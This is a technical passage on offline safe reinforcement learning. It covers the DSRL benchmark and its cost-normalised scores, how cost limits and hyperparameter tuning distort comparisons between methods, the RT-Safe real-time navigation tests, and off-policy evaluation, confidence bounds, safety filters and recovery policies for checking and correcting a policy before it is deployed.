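| Safety-Gymnasium, speed limits | 5 | 1,000 | 11,399 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 100 to 500 | 14,498 |
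| MetaDrive | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

DSRL's robot data consists of trajectories recorded while training several online safe-learning algorithms on each task and gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. Its driving data comes from a rule-based driver whose aggressiveness was varied. The trajectories for each task were then merged and thinned out wherever many had nearly the same total reward and total cost, which keeps rare kinds of behaviour from disappearing among common ones. The share of dangerous trajectories in a DSRL dataset is therefore partly a design choice and doesn't show how often they would appear in a real operator's log.

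Liu and colleagues plot each dataset with one dot per trajectory, showing total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical. In the Bullet and speed-limit tasks, the highest reward mostly rises with cost, because breaking the limit allows more reward. The plots for Goal, Button and Push show no clear rise. These tasks have random layouts, and sometimes the robot starts with a clear path to the target, so the data contains high-reward, low-cost trajectories that depended heavily on luck. A learner that imitates them may copy behaviour that is dangerous in other layouts.

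DSRL also includes filters that make the datasets harder in controlled ways. One filter keeps only a fraction of the trajectories. In tests with this filter, most algorithms had lower costs with more data. BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data, while the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) still performed well with sparse data.

Liu and colleagues also filtered trajectories by their position on the cost-reward plot. They made a "tempting" dataset by discarding the higher-reward half of the trajectories in the lower half of the cost range. On the Bullet tasks, policies trained on this dataset usually had high reward and high cost. Discarding high-reward trajectories from the upper half of the cost range instead tended to lower the cost.

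The last filter simulates bad records by relabelling up to 10 percent of the high-cost trajectories with a high reward and a cost below the limit. CPQ's reward then fell sharply on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and its cost rose. Filtering by total cost, as BC-Safe does, removes none of the relabelled trajectories because their recorded costs are below the limit.

### Turning totals into scores

Let $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ be a policy's average total reward and cost per episode, without discounting, and let $l$ be the cost limit. DSRL's two scores are

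$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi}{l}.$$

The constants $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. If the cost limit is zero, a small positive number is added to both the numerator and the denominator of the cost score. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, and reward is considered only for safe policies.

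Suppose the recorded returns for a task run from −5 to 25, and a policy averages a return of 13 and a cost of 24. Its normalised reward is $18/30 = 0.6$. With a limit of 20, its normalised cost is 1.2, so the policy is unsafe. With limits of 40 and 80, its normalised cost is 0.6 and 0.3 respectively.

The trajectory that sets $r_{\max}$ may have broken the limit, so safe policies may be unable to score 1, and 0.5 may be close to the best they can do. A negative score means that the policy earned less reward than any recorded trajectory.

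Liu and colleagues average each task's scores over three cost limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes, or 180 episodes in all. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. The policy in the example has an average normalized cost of 0.7, so it counts as safe even though it exceeded the strictest limit. In Safety-Gymnasium, a policy that behaves the same way under every limit can have a cost of up to about 34, which is 71 percent above the strictest limit, and still count as safe.

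The limits also differ in strictness between tasks. A cost of 20 in a 1,000-step episode means the robot violated the constraint 2 percent of the time. Episodes for the ball in Bullet's Run task last only 100 steps, so a limit of 40 allows violations 40 percent of the time. For the car in the same task, no recorded trajectory has a cost above 40, so the whole dataset counts as safe at that limit.

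### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In their 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues reported Safety-Gymnasium averages of 0.27 reward at 0.60 cost for BC-Safe, 0.48 at 1.01 for CDT and 0.36 at 3.15 for CPQ. The journal version gives 0.34 at 0.75 for BC-Safe, 0.54 at 1.06 for CDT and 0.27 at 2.79 for CPQ. The preprint averaged 15 representative tasks, and the journal version averages all 21, adding the four Circle tasks and two with speed limits. Scores on the shared tasks did not change, so the added tasks alone moved BC-Safe ahead of CPQ on reward.

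Later papers have changed the limits as well as the tasks. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all 38 tasks but a single limit of 10. Its method, QPT, adds reward and cost critics to a transformer like CDT's. Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 tasks, with limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. MoViL's published scores cover 17 tasks at a limit of 10. The table gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost.

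| Method | Cost limits | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe (2024) | three per task | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT (2024) | three per task | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CPQ (2024) | three per task | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| QPT (September 2026) | 10 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| FOCAL (November 2026) | 10 and 5 | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |
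| MoViL (November 2026) | 10 | not tested | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.03 |

In other recent work, Su and colleagues (2025) tested B2R on all 38 tasks and kept three limits per task. *Beyond Hard Constraints* also used all 38 tasks, and its budget-based method met its limits on every one.

The newer methods are clearly better than those of 2023 at staying within a limit while still doing the task, but ranking them against each other is much harder. FOCAL's average reward on Safety-Gymnasium is 0.47 and QPT's is 0.42, but FOCAL's average covers nine tasks and QPT's covers 21. On the nine tasks that both papers report, where both use a limit of 10, QPT averages a reward of 0.53 and a cost of 0.58, both higher than FOCAL's.

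The choice of tasks affects safety scores even more. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, FISOR's average normalised cost was 0.31 on FOCAL's nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 3.2 on the other twelve. It exceeded the limit on five of those twelve, including all four Circle tasks, and on one of them its cost was 12.8 times the limit. A paper that tests only FOCAL's nine tasks can report FISOR as safe on all of them. *GAS* (2026), by contrast, uses only Run and Circle tasks, 12 in all.

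Like FISOR, *EpiFlow* (2026) never uses the cost limit in training and applies a limit of 10 only to report its results. The same policy, with a cost of 8, would count as safe at a limit of 10 and unsafe at a limit of 5.

Even the scores for older methods need checking. Hu and colleagues write that they ran all the rival methods themselves with a cost limit of 10. On the four Button tasks, however, their scores for BCQ-Lagrangian, CPQ and COptiDICE are identical to those Liu and colleagues had averaged over limits of 20, 40 and 80. For CPQ on Car's first Button task, that score is a cost of 9.66 times the limit, whereas Keswani and colleagues report 40.06 times at a limit of 10. Their figure amounts to about 400 per episode, well above the 250 of the highest-cost trajectory in the dataset. Any error in the scores for these three methods would change QPT's advantage over them, but not QPT's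 own scores.

### What an average hides

A count of the tasks on which a method met its cost limit is more informative than its average cost, though the count treats small and huge violations alike. On Safety-Gymnasium, CDT's average cost was 1.06, slightly above the limit of 1. It exceeded the limit on 12 of the 16 navigation tasks, averaging 1.26 across the 16, and met it on all five speed-limit tasks, averaging 0.41. BC-Safe's average was 0.75, but it exceeded the limit on four tasks, and on one of them its cost was 3.38 times the limit.

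Averages over training runs can also hide failures, as they did for CPQ on the drone task. FOCAL's normalised cost on Car's second Goal task averages 0.65 over three runs, which counts as a success. But the standard deviation of 1.10 implies that one run had nearly twice the permitted cost and the other two had almost none.

Averaging over episodes hides cases like Plunge, the earlier example policy that is harmless in nine episodes out of ten and far over the limit in the tenth. Tetteh and Fleming found that, for agents trained online, designers can bring the worst episodes within the limit when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes are common in the locomotion tasks, so an average that combines these tasks with navigation among dense hazards can hide which tasks the bad episodes come from.

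Scores also depend on task design. Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium define their Circle tasks in almost the same way, but many algorithms stay safe only in Bullet-Safety-Gym. For the car, CDT's cost was 0.95 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 1.73 on the first level in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps. The cost limits also differ, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

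Sometimes the scoring formula itself is unclear. *Beyond Hard Constraints* says that it uses DSRL's standard metrics, but prints the normalised cost as

$$\frac{C_\pi - C_{\min}}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}}.$$

With this formula, a policy would score 1 at the highest cost in the range, not at the cost limit. If costs ranged from 0 to 100, a policy with a cost of 30 and a limit of 20 would score 0.3 instead of 1.5. The formula may be only a misprint, but readers need to know which formula produced the scores.

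### Tuning by running the policy

Researchers must choose a learning algorithm's settings, called hyperparameters, such as the strength of pessimism or the size of a learning step. In supervised learning, they do this by checking predictions on held-out data. Offline learning has no equally simple check, because held-out trajectories show what the behaviour policy did, not what the new policy would do. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) observes that most papers therefore run their policies in the simulator and report the best settings, a practice it calls contrary to the spirit of offline learning.

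Liu and colleagues openly state that they tuned the safety settings of their algorithms at a cost limit of 40, using test runs in the simulator, because they wanted to measure the best each algorithm could do. They then scored the final policy from each training run. *Beyond Hard Constraints* also scores the final policy, and criticises earlier work that tested a policy every 20,000 steps over a million steps of training and reported the best of the 50 results.

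On benchmarks with hazards, testing several settings and reporting only one that passes can make an unsafe method look safe. Suppose a designer tries ten settings, and each produces a policy whose true cost is 5 percent above the limit. If the measured cost has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the limit, each policy has a 31 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is more than 97 percent, and a designer who reports only that one will report an unsafe policy as safe.

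Hu and colleagues state that they report the setting with the highest reward among those with a normalised cost below 1. QPT's scores look like the result of this rule. Its normalised cost is between 0.90 and 0.99 on 13 of the 38 tasks and never above 1. If each of those 13 policies had a one-in-five chance of exceeding the limit in a new test, all 13 would pass again only about 5 percent of the time.

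The same rule seems to have helped the older methods. On the driving tasks, BC-Safe's average reward rose from 0.18 in the tests by Liu and colleagues to 0.36 in those by Hu and colleagues, while its cost fell from 0.58 to 0.13. The limit of 10 in the later tests left BC-Safe no more trajectories to copy than the earlier limits of 10, 20 and 40, so one would expect its reward to fall. Tuning is probably not the only cause, but the two papers' results for the same simple method differ by as much as many of the gains reported for new methods.

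*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) proposed reporting performance as a function of how many test runs the designer may make. That number may be zero for a robot that must not enter a hazard even once. Behaviour cloning was often the better choice when the number was small, perhaps partly because it has fewer settings to tune. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews several such proposals, including one that first calibrates offline estimates on policies of known quality.

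### When the data does the work

A method can also meet the cost limit because of behavior already in its dataset. Liu and colleagues included a policy that clones every trajectory and ignores costs. It met the limit on seven of the 38 tasks, so staying within the limit on those tasks is no evidence that a safety mechanism works. On Car's first Goal task, for example, this policy had a reward of 0.39 at a cost of 0.33, while BC-Safe, which trains only on the safe trajectories, had a reward of 0.24 at a cost of 0.28.

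For each task, Haroon and Fleming's controls clone as many trajectories as are truly safe, but choose them at random, by highest return or by lowest return. If a random selection of the same size did as well as the safety filter, the filter would be adding no benefit. The lowest-return control tests whether the filter has merely learned to prefer low rewards, which could make it look like a safety method because slow, cautious trajectories often have low costs. Haroon and Fleming also report raw costs next to the limits, so readers don't have to undo a normalisation.

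Studies of imitation methods often change the data. Seo and colleagues rearranged DSRL into safe demonstrations, high-reward demonstrations and a larger unlabelled set, and withheld the rewards and costs from the learner. Their scores are on the DSRL scale, but the learner faced a different problem, in which part of the data was already sorted by safety.

### Benchmarks other than DSRL

D4RL, the usual benchmark for ordinary offline learning, records no costs. As *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, its normalised score is

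$$100 \times \frac{\text{average return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert's return} - \text{random policy's return}}.$$

D4RL scores returns on a scale where 0 is the return from random behaviour and 100 is an expert's. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, these two returns are about −280 and 12,135, so a return of 6,000 scores 50.6. On DSRL's scale, 0 and 1 are instead the worst and best recorded trajectories. A D4RL score can show that a method handles missing data well, but not whether it avoids a hazard that the data covers.

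OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, has an offline suite built on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It is useful mainly as a second implementation of the algorithms. NeoRL-2 (2025) is closer to real control problems. Its tasks include delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety constraints, and its limited data come from conventional controllers.

### RT-Safe and hazards that move while the agent decides

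All of these simulators pause while the agent chooses an action. In *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the simulation keeps running. An agent must follow 36 routes through five simulated city maps, using camera images and text. It chooses among 16 actions, such as walking four metres, turning or waiting. The hazards include pedestrians, vehicles, and patches that make the agent trip or slip. Entering the road illegally or ignoring a signal also counts against it. Most contacts only delay the agent, but a collision with a vehicle ends the episode.

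The tests covered eight vision-language models (which take images as well as text), including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On the most crowded version of the routes, the tests compared a world that pauses while the model is thinking with one that doesn't.

| | Paused world | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
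| Collisions per episode | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Collisions while deciding | 0 | 34.3 |

GPT-6 Astra reached the destination on all 36 routes in real time but averaged about 30 collisions. When the models used more reasoning effort than their default, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode, because the extra time they spent in the way of pedestrians outweighed a small improvement in their actions. The instructions to the models also differed between the two modes, so the comparison does not isolate timing perfectly. In many of these collisions, a pedestrian walks into an agent that is standing still, which is a milder failure than the totals suggest.

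Xu, Ren and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, offline on data from a planner that had access to the simulator's hidden state, including each pedestrian's speed. Their method combined the value estimates of implicit Q-learning with the pessimism term of conservative Q-learning. The reward was 1 per metre of progress minus 0.1 per second, with penalties of 10 for a collision while acting, 5 for a collision while deciding and 10 for a traffic violation. If we ignore discounting and the delay after a contact, avoiding a collision increases the total reward only if it takes less than about 100 extra seconds.

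They tested each policy on 16 routes in two unfamiliar maps, twice per route, with a fixed three-second delay before every action.

| Policy | Reached the destination | Collisions per 100 metres | Vehicle collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no training | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.31 |
| Behaviour cloning, planner's data | 87.5% | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| Offline learning, planner's data | 78.1% | 3.7 | 0.22 |
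| Offline learning, planner's data and its own | 87.5% | 2.0 | 0.12 |

With the same data, offline learning had 1.8 times fewer collisions per 100 metres than cloning, but it reached the destination less often. The headline figure of 3.4 times compares the last row with a clone that had less data. The extra data came from running the first learned policy on the training maps for 120 episodes, including crashes. An operator who can't risk a trial run could only use the methods up to the third row.

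Vehicle collisions, the most serious kind, were as frequent as with cloning. Each policy had 0.12 per episode, or four in 32 test episodes, which is too few to distinguish the two policies. The reward also had no term for the patches that make the agent trip or slip, and the results for the trained policies don't include them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model learned to avoid these patches, which are the hazards most like the circles on Safety-Gymnasium's floor.

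## Checking and correcting a policy before it is deployed

A benchmark runs the finished policy in a simulator and counts its violations. A hospital or factory may have no simulator, and a trial run could cause the harm it is meant to rule out. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates how many violations a new policy would commit, using records of what other policies did. If the estimate is too high or too uncertain, the designer can reject the policy or try to correct it.

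### Fitting a cost critic to a finished policy

Le and colleagues proposed a method called fitted Q evaluation. It takes a fixed policy $\pi$ and works in rounds. Round $k$ computes a target for every logged transition,

$$y = c + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(s', \pi(s')\big),$$

and fits a new function $Q_k(s,a)$ to these targets by ordinary regression. After the last round, the policy's estimated cost is the average of $Q(s, \pi(s))$ over the starting states. Suppose a trip has three steps and the last one incurs a cost of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and estimates that start at zero, the first round gives the three steps values of 0, 0 and 1. The second gives 0, 0.9 and 1, and the third 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

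Le and colleagues tested fitted Q evaluation inside their constrained learner on an eight-by-eight grid with holes. The data came from 5,000 trips by a policy that mixed random moves into the shortest path. Stepping into a hole had a constraint cost of 1, and the limit of 0.1 was about three-quarters of the logged policy's cost. The learned policy always met the limit and reached the goal more often than the logged one. On the grid, fitted Q evaluation was about as accurate as the best of three methods that reweight the logged trips. On a harder racing task with camera images, it estimated a constraint cost much more accurately than all three.

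Fitted Q evaluation can go wrong in the term $Q(s', \pi(s'))$ when the policy chooses an action that is missing from the data. Like any other cost critic, it has no data to correct its estimate for that action, so it may estimate the cost of Ledge as zero, and running more rounds doesn't help.

Le and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. They require a finite coefficient $\beta$, which measures how much more often any sequence of policies could visit a state and action than the data does. Their bound then multiplies the regression error by

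$$\sqrt{\beta}\;\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}},$$

which is $30\sqrt{\beta}$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about $995\sqrt{\beta}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. Their example of failure is a "combination lock", a task in which only one long sequence of actions leads to the end. If the logged policy picks between two actions at random, about one trip in a million completes a lock of 20 steps.

Even where the data is adequate, the estimate may not be precise enough for a cost limit. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that switches between a reward-seeking policy and a cautious one, using a cost critic to filter their actions. The agent became overly cautious and earned little reward when fitted Q evaluation supplied both the reward and cost estimates, but did about as well as before when it supplied only the reward estimates. The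 likely reason, which also made cost critics hard to train, is that cost estimates have to be accurate, while reward estimates only have to rank the actions.

### Reweighting logged trips

Importance sampling needs no critic. It gives each logged trip a weight equal to the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one,

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

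and averages the weighted costs. The estimate is right on average if the data covers everything the new policy does and the designer knows the old policy's probabilities. But the ratios multiply. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 13,800. If it is 0.9 at each step, the weight is about 0.00003.

This matters more the further apart the policies are. Suppose the old policy picks between two actions at random and the new one prefers the first by 55 to 45, so the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. A trip then gets a weight of 13,800 only if the old policy picks the first action 100 times in a row, which will never happen in practice. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 1,000 logged trips are equivalent to about 370 trips with the new policy. If the new policy prefers the first action by 90 to 10, no log of realistic size is equivalent to even one trip.

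*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow at least as fast as $2^H$, even when each reward is weighted only by the ratios up to that step. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), which gives this problem its name, proposes weighting states by how often each policy visits them. This avoids the long product of ratios, but the visit frequencies must also be estimated. Weighting by state often helps, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that neither it nor the per-step weighting is guaranteed to reduce the variance in tasks of finite length.

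A safety decision also needs a confidence bound, and strict bounds depend on the largest possible importance weight. In the 100-step example, suppose the designer wants to estimate a cost between 0 and 1 to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the distribution except its range, requires about 35 billion trips. If the designer assumes that the average is normally distributed, about 1,000 are enough. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which combines a learned value function with importance weights to reduce variance, notes that people generally use the normal approximation for this reason. The approximation is least reliable when a few rare trips account for most of the cost, as is often the case with hazards.

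Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a strict bound that is much tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. (This Thomas is not the one whose penalty bound appeared earlier.) They cap every weighted return at a threshold, which can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. They tested it on 100,000 trips in a 20-step task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but values above a billion were possible. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity that can't be negative, while the capped version gave 0.154.

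When the new policy takes actions that the data lacks, this method underestimates both returns and costs, because the weighted average leaves out whatever follows from those actions. A low return estimate is cautious, but a low cost estimate makes the policy look safer than it is. For example, a policy that always takes Ledge gives every logged trip a weight of zero, so its estimated cost is zero. Capping also lowers cost estimates. The designer can avoid both problems by estimating a safety score instead, such as 1 minus a cost that lies between 0 and 1, and requiring a high lower bound on it. The policy that always takes Ledge would then fail the check because its estimated safety score is zero.

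*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) builds bounds from Q-functions instead. The method collects all sufficiently smooth Q-functions consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level and finds the highest and lowest values among them. For a cost, the designer would compare the highest value with the limit. How informative the bound is for an unlogged action depends on how smooth the true Q-function is.

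### Tests that may return no policy

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) turned their bound into a complete procedure in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The procedure uses a fifth of the logged trips to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. It returns the candidate if the lower bound on the candidate's performance reaches a required level, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

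The split matters because a designer who tests many policies will probably find a bad one that passes by luck, as with tuning in a simulator. Choosing the candidate beforehand means testing only one policy. On the hill-climbing task, the strict version needed 900 trips to find an improvement, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate. Versions with approximate bounds needed fewer trips. In repeated use on this task, less than 0.6 percent of the policies that passed were worse than required, well below the permitted 5 percent.

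That procedure protects only the return. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended it to any measure of harm $g$ that the user can compute from recorded outcomes. If $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns from data $D$, the requirement is

$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The new algorithm was tested on insulin dosing for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, where the harm was an increase in low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised it. The new algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. In this test, $g$ compared the new policy with the old one. If the old policy regularly crossed a hazard, a new one that crossed it equally often would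 pass, so a designer who wants less harm than the old policy causes has to set an absolute limit.

The guarantee depends on the future resembling the past, because a test on last year's records can't detect a hazard that appeared this year. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* states this assumption and calls its guarantees approximate where the assumption fails.

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) instead builds the safety requirement into training, for recommender systems that have to try items missing from the log. In simulations with a range of logging policies, its method never broke the safety constraint. A naive version often broke it when the logging policy was nearly optimal, and a version with conservative Q-learning often broke it when the logging policy was weaker. Each result comes from 30 runs.

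### How much a clean record can show

Thirty runs without a failure don't show that failures are impossible. If each episode has an independent probability $p$ of a violation, $n$ episodes pass without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
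|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 20 clean episodes, a common number in benchmark tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate at which the policy enters the hazard is still about one trip in seven. After 60 clean episodes, the bound is about 5 percent, and with one violation in 60 it would be 7.7 percent. Logged data provides even less evidence, because only trips similar to those the new policy would take are relevant. If the log contains 9,999 trips Through and 3 trips Around, as in an earlier example, and all 3 trips Around were clean, the upper bound on the violation rate of Around is 63 percent.

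Haroon and Fleming calculated this kind of bound from the 100 test episodes they ran for each policy. They point out that the average cost is harder to bound, because one very bad episode could change it a great deal. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and each step costs at most 1. With the strict bound they mention, which uses the observed variance, 100 episodes with no cost show only that the average is below about 87. It takes about 350 such episodes to bring the bound below a limit of 25.

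They also looked for warning signs of bad training runs, which differ from good ones only in their random seed. Three statistics of the selected training data had correlations of only 0.30 to 0.36 with the cost the policy later incurred over 2,000 episodes. They conclude that only running the policy can reveal a bad seed. An operator who can't risk that test has to rely on estimates from logged data or a mechanism that corrects the policy's actions as it runs.

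### Replacing an action that the critic rejects

The most direct correction leaves the policy alone and checks each action it proposes. If the cost critic's estimate for action $a$ is above the limit $l$, a filter replaces it with the nearest action that the critic accepts. When actions are continuous and the critic is roughly linear near $a$, with gradient $g = \nabla_a Q_c(s,a)$, the replacement is

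$$a' = a - \frac{\max\big(0,\; Q_c(s,a) - l\big)}{\|g\|^2}\, g.$$

Suppose the policy proposes a steering angle of 0.8, where the estimated cost is 0.5 and its gradient is 1.5. If the cost limit is 0.2, the filter reduces the angle to 0.6. This correction depends on the critic being accurate for both actions and on some acceptable action existing.

Other filters use a different safety function. Wang and Zhang describe V-OCBF, which learns a control barrier function and a model of the environment from offline data and uses both to correct actions. Their own method, MoViL, also replaces actions whose predicted safety is low. It had low safety costs in tests, but the tests measured the whole method, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

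A filter adds little if the policy was trained with the same critic, because the dangerous actions that remain after training are mostly those whose cost the critic underestimates. FOCAL's critic, for example, accepted up to a quarter of the actions that came just before or during a violation. A filter can even make a safe policy dangerous. If the critic estimates a cost of 0.25 for Around and zero for Ledge, a limit of 0.2 moves the agent from Around to Ledge.

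*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) reduces the risk by comparing the limit with an upper confidence bound on the cost, which adds a margin for uncertainty. Suppose five critics estimate the cost of Ledge at 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average is 0.2, which is just acceptable, but adding one standard deviation raises it above 0.4. The margin leaves fewer policies to choose from, a drawback acknowledged in the paper. The margin also doesn't help if all five critics make the same mistake.

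### Handing over to a recovery policy

A filter changes one action at a time, but getting out of danger can take a whole sequence of them. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train two policies. The task policy pursues reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy only tries to reduce danger, and it takes over whenever a safety critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky. The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. For transitions before the violation itself, its target is

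$$\gamma_{\text{risk}}\, Q_{\text{risk}}(s', a'),$$

and the target is 1 in a violating state, where the episode ends. The recovery policy takes over when $Q_{\text{risk}}$ exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$.

The critic and the recovery policy first learn from logged violations, so the method requires someone to supply them. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the violations deliberately. In the navigation tasks, they started the agent in different places and drove it at the nearest obstacle. In a task that involved lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, the log had 20,000 transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good results. The task policy then learned online, with the recovery policy in place to prevent violations.

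Recovery RL was compared with other methods by the ratio of successes to violations during this online training, with 1 added to each count. Its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times in a test on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. These figures measure how safely an agent practises, so they don't directly apply to a finished offline policy. In a further test, closer to the offline case, performance fell much less when the critic and the recovery policy learned only from the log, with no updates during practice, than when they did not learn from the log.

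In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. The critic had detected the danger, but too late or when there was no way out. Discounting may be one cause, since it can hide a distant violation, as it does in FISOR. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the task policy keeps control even if its action makes a violation certain in six steps. Setting $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ to 1 would remove this error. Thananjeyan and colleagues also suggest using such late warnings to call a human supervisor.

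The recovery policy also relies on the critic both to decide when it takes over and to choose its actions. If the critic underestimates a hazard, the recovery policy never takes over. If it does take over, it looks for the actions with the lowest estimated risk, which may be the ones whose risk the critic underestimates most. In the block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the environment did much better than one trained directly on the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues think the planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

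### Steering a policy that nobody may retrain

Sometimes an organisation has approved a policy and can't retrain it, because the data is no longer available or any change would require a new approval. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, combine such a frozen policy $\pi$ with a second one, $\rho$, that represents a new objective:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\, \rho(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha}.$$

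A larger $\alpha$ keeps the result closer to the frozen policy. If $\pi$ splits its trips evenly between Through and Around, and $\rho$ takes Through on 5 percent of trips, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a policy that takes Through on 19 percent. But if the frozen policy always takes Through, so does the new one, regardless of $\rho$. The formula can only change the proportions of actions that the frozen policy already takes, so it can't introduce Ledge.

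For continuous actions with normal distributions, the formula averages the two policies' mean actions and gives more weight to the policy with the smaller standard deviation. Suppose the frozen policy has a mean speed of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second has a mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the combined mean is 0.68. If the second policy's standard deviation were 1, the combined mean would be 0.79, close to the frozen policy's 0.8.

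Weighting the two policies by precision gives some protection against a bad second policy. When Hossain and colleagues used a random second policy in simulated robot tasks, the precision-weighted combination had an average return of 1,500, compared with 1,411 for the frozen policy, 164 for a simple average of the two policies and 86 for the random policy alone. The protection was much weaker when they added noise to a trained second policy, and the combination's average return fell to 640. With an undertrained second policy, it was 1,110.

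Steering also made good policies perform worse. When the frozen policy had learned from partly expert data, the combination did worse than the frozen policy alone in 41 of 45 tests. In one, a walking robot's return fell from 4,920 to 78, even though the frozen policy had 90 percent of the weight in the formula. Hossain and colleagues leave open how to predict such failures before deployment.

All these tests changed the robot's goal, for example from speed to efficiency, and none measured a safety cost. To apply the method to hazards, a designer would need a second policy that avoids them, probably trained with a cost critic. If that critic is wrong, the weighting helps only when the second policy also has a large spread, because a mistaken policy with a small spread still gets full weight. Averaging can also be dangerous when both policies are safe. If one steers left around an obstacle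 and the other steers right, their average goes straight into it.

### Fine-tuning with new experience

Unlike these corrections, fine-tuning can give the critic information that the dataset lacks, because the policy keeps learning after deployment, but the policy may enter a hazard while it learns. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* includes a cautious version of fine-tuning called Daedalus. It runs a trusted policy for a batch of trips, looks for a better candidate and adopts the candidate only if it passes the safety test. It then repeats these steps with the best policy so far.

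On the hill-climbing task, Daedalus reached a normalised return of 0.70 to 0.86 after 200 trips with the two approximate tests, compared with about 0.6 for a single test on 200 trips from the initial policy. Its later trips came from better policies, so they provided more information about which changes would improve the return further. Safety meant a return no lower than the initial policy's, and the task had no hazard region. The tested version also reused old test data, which the proof doesn't strictly allow.

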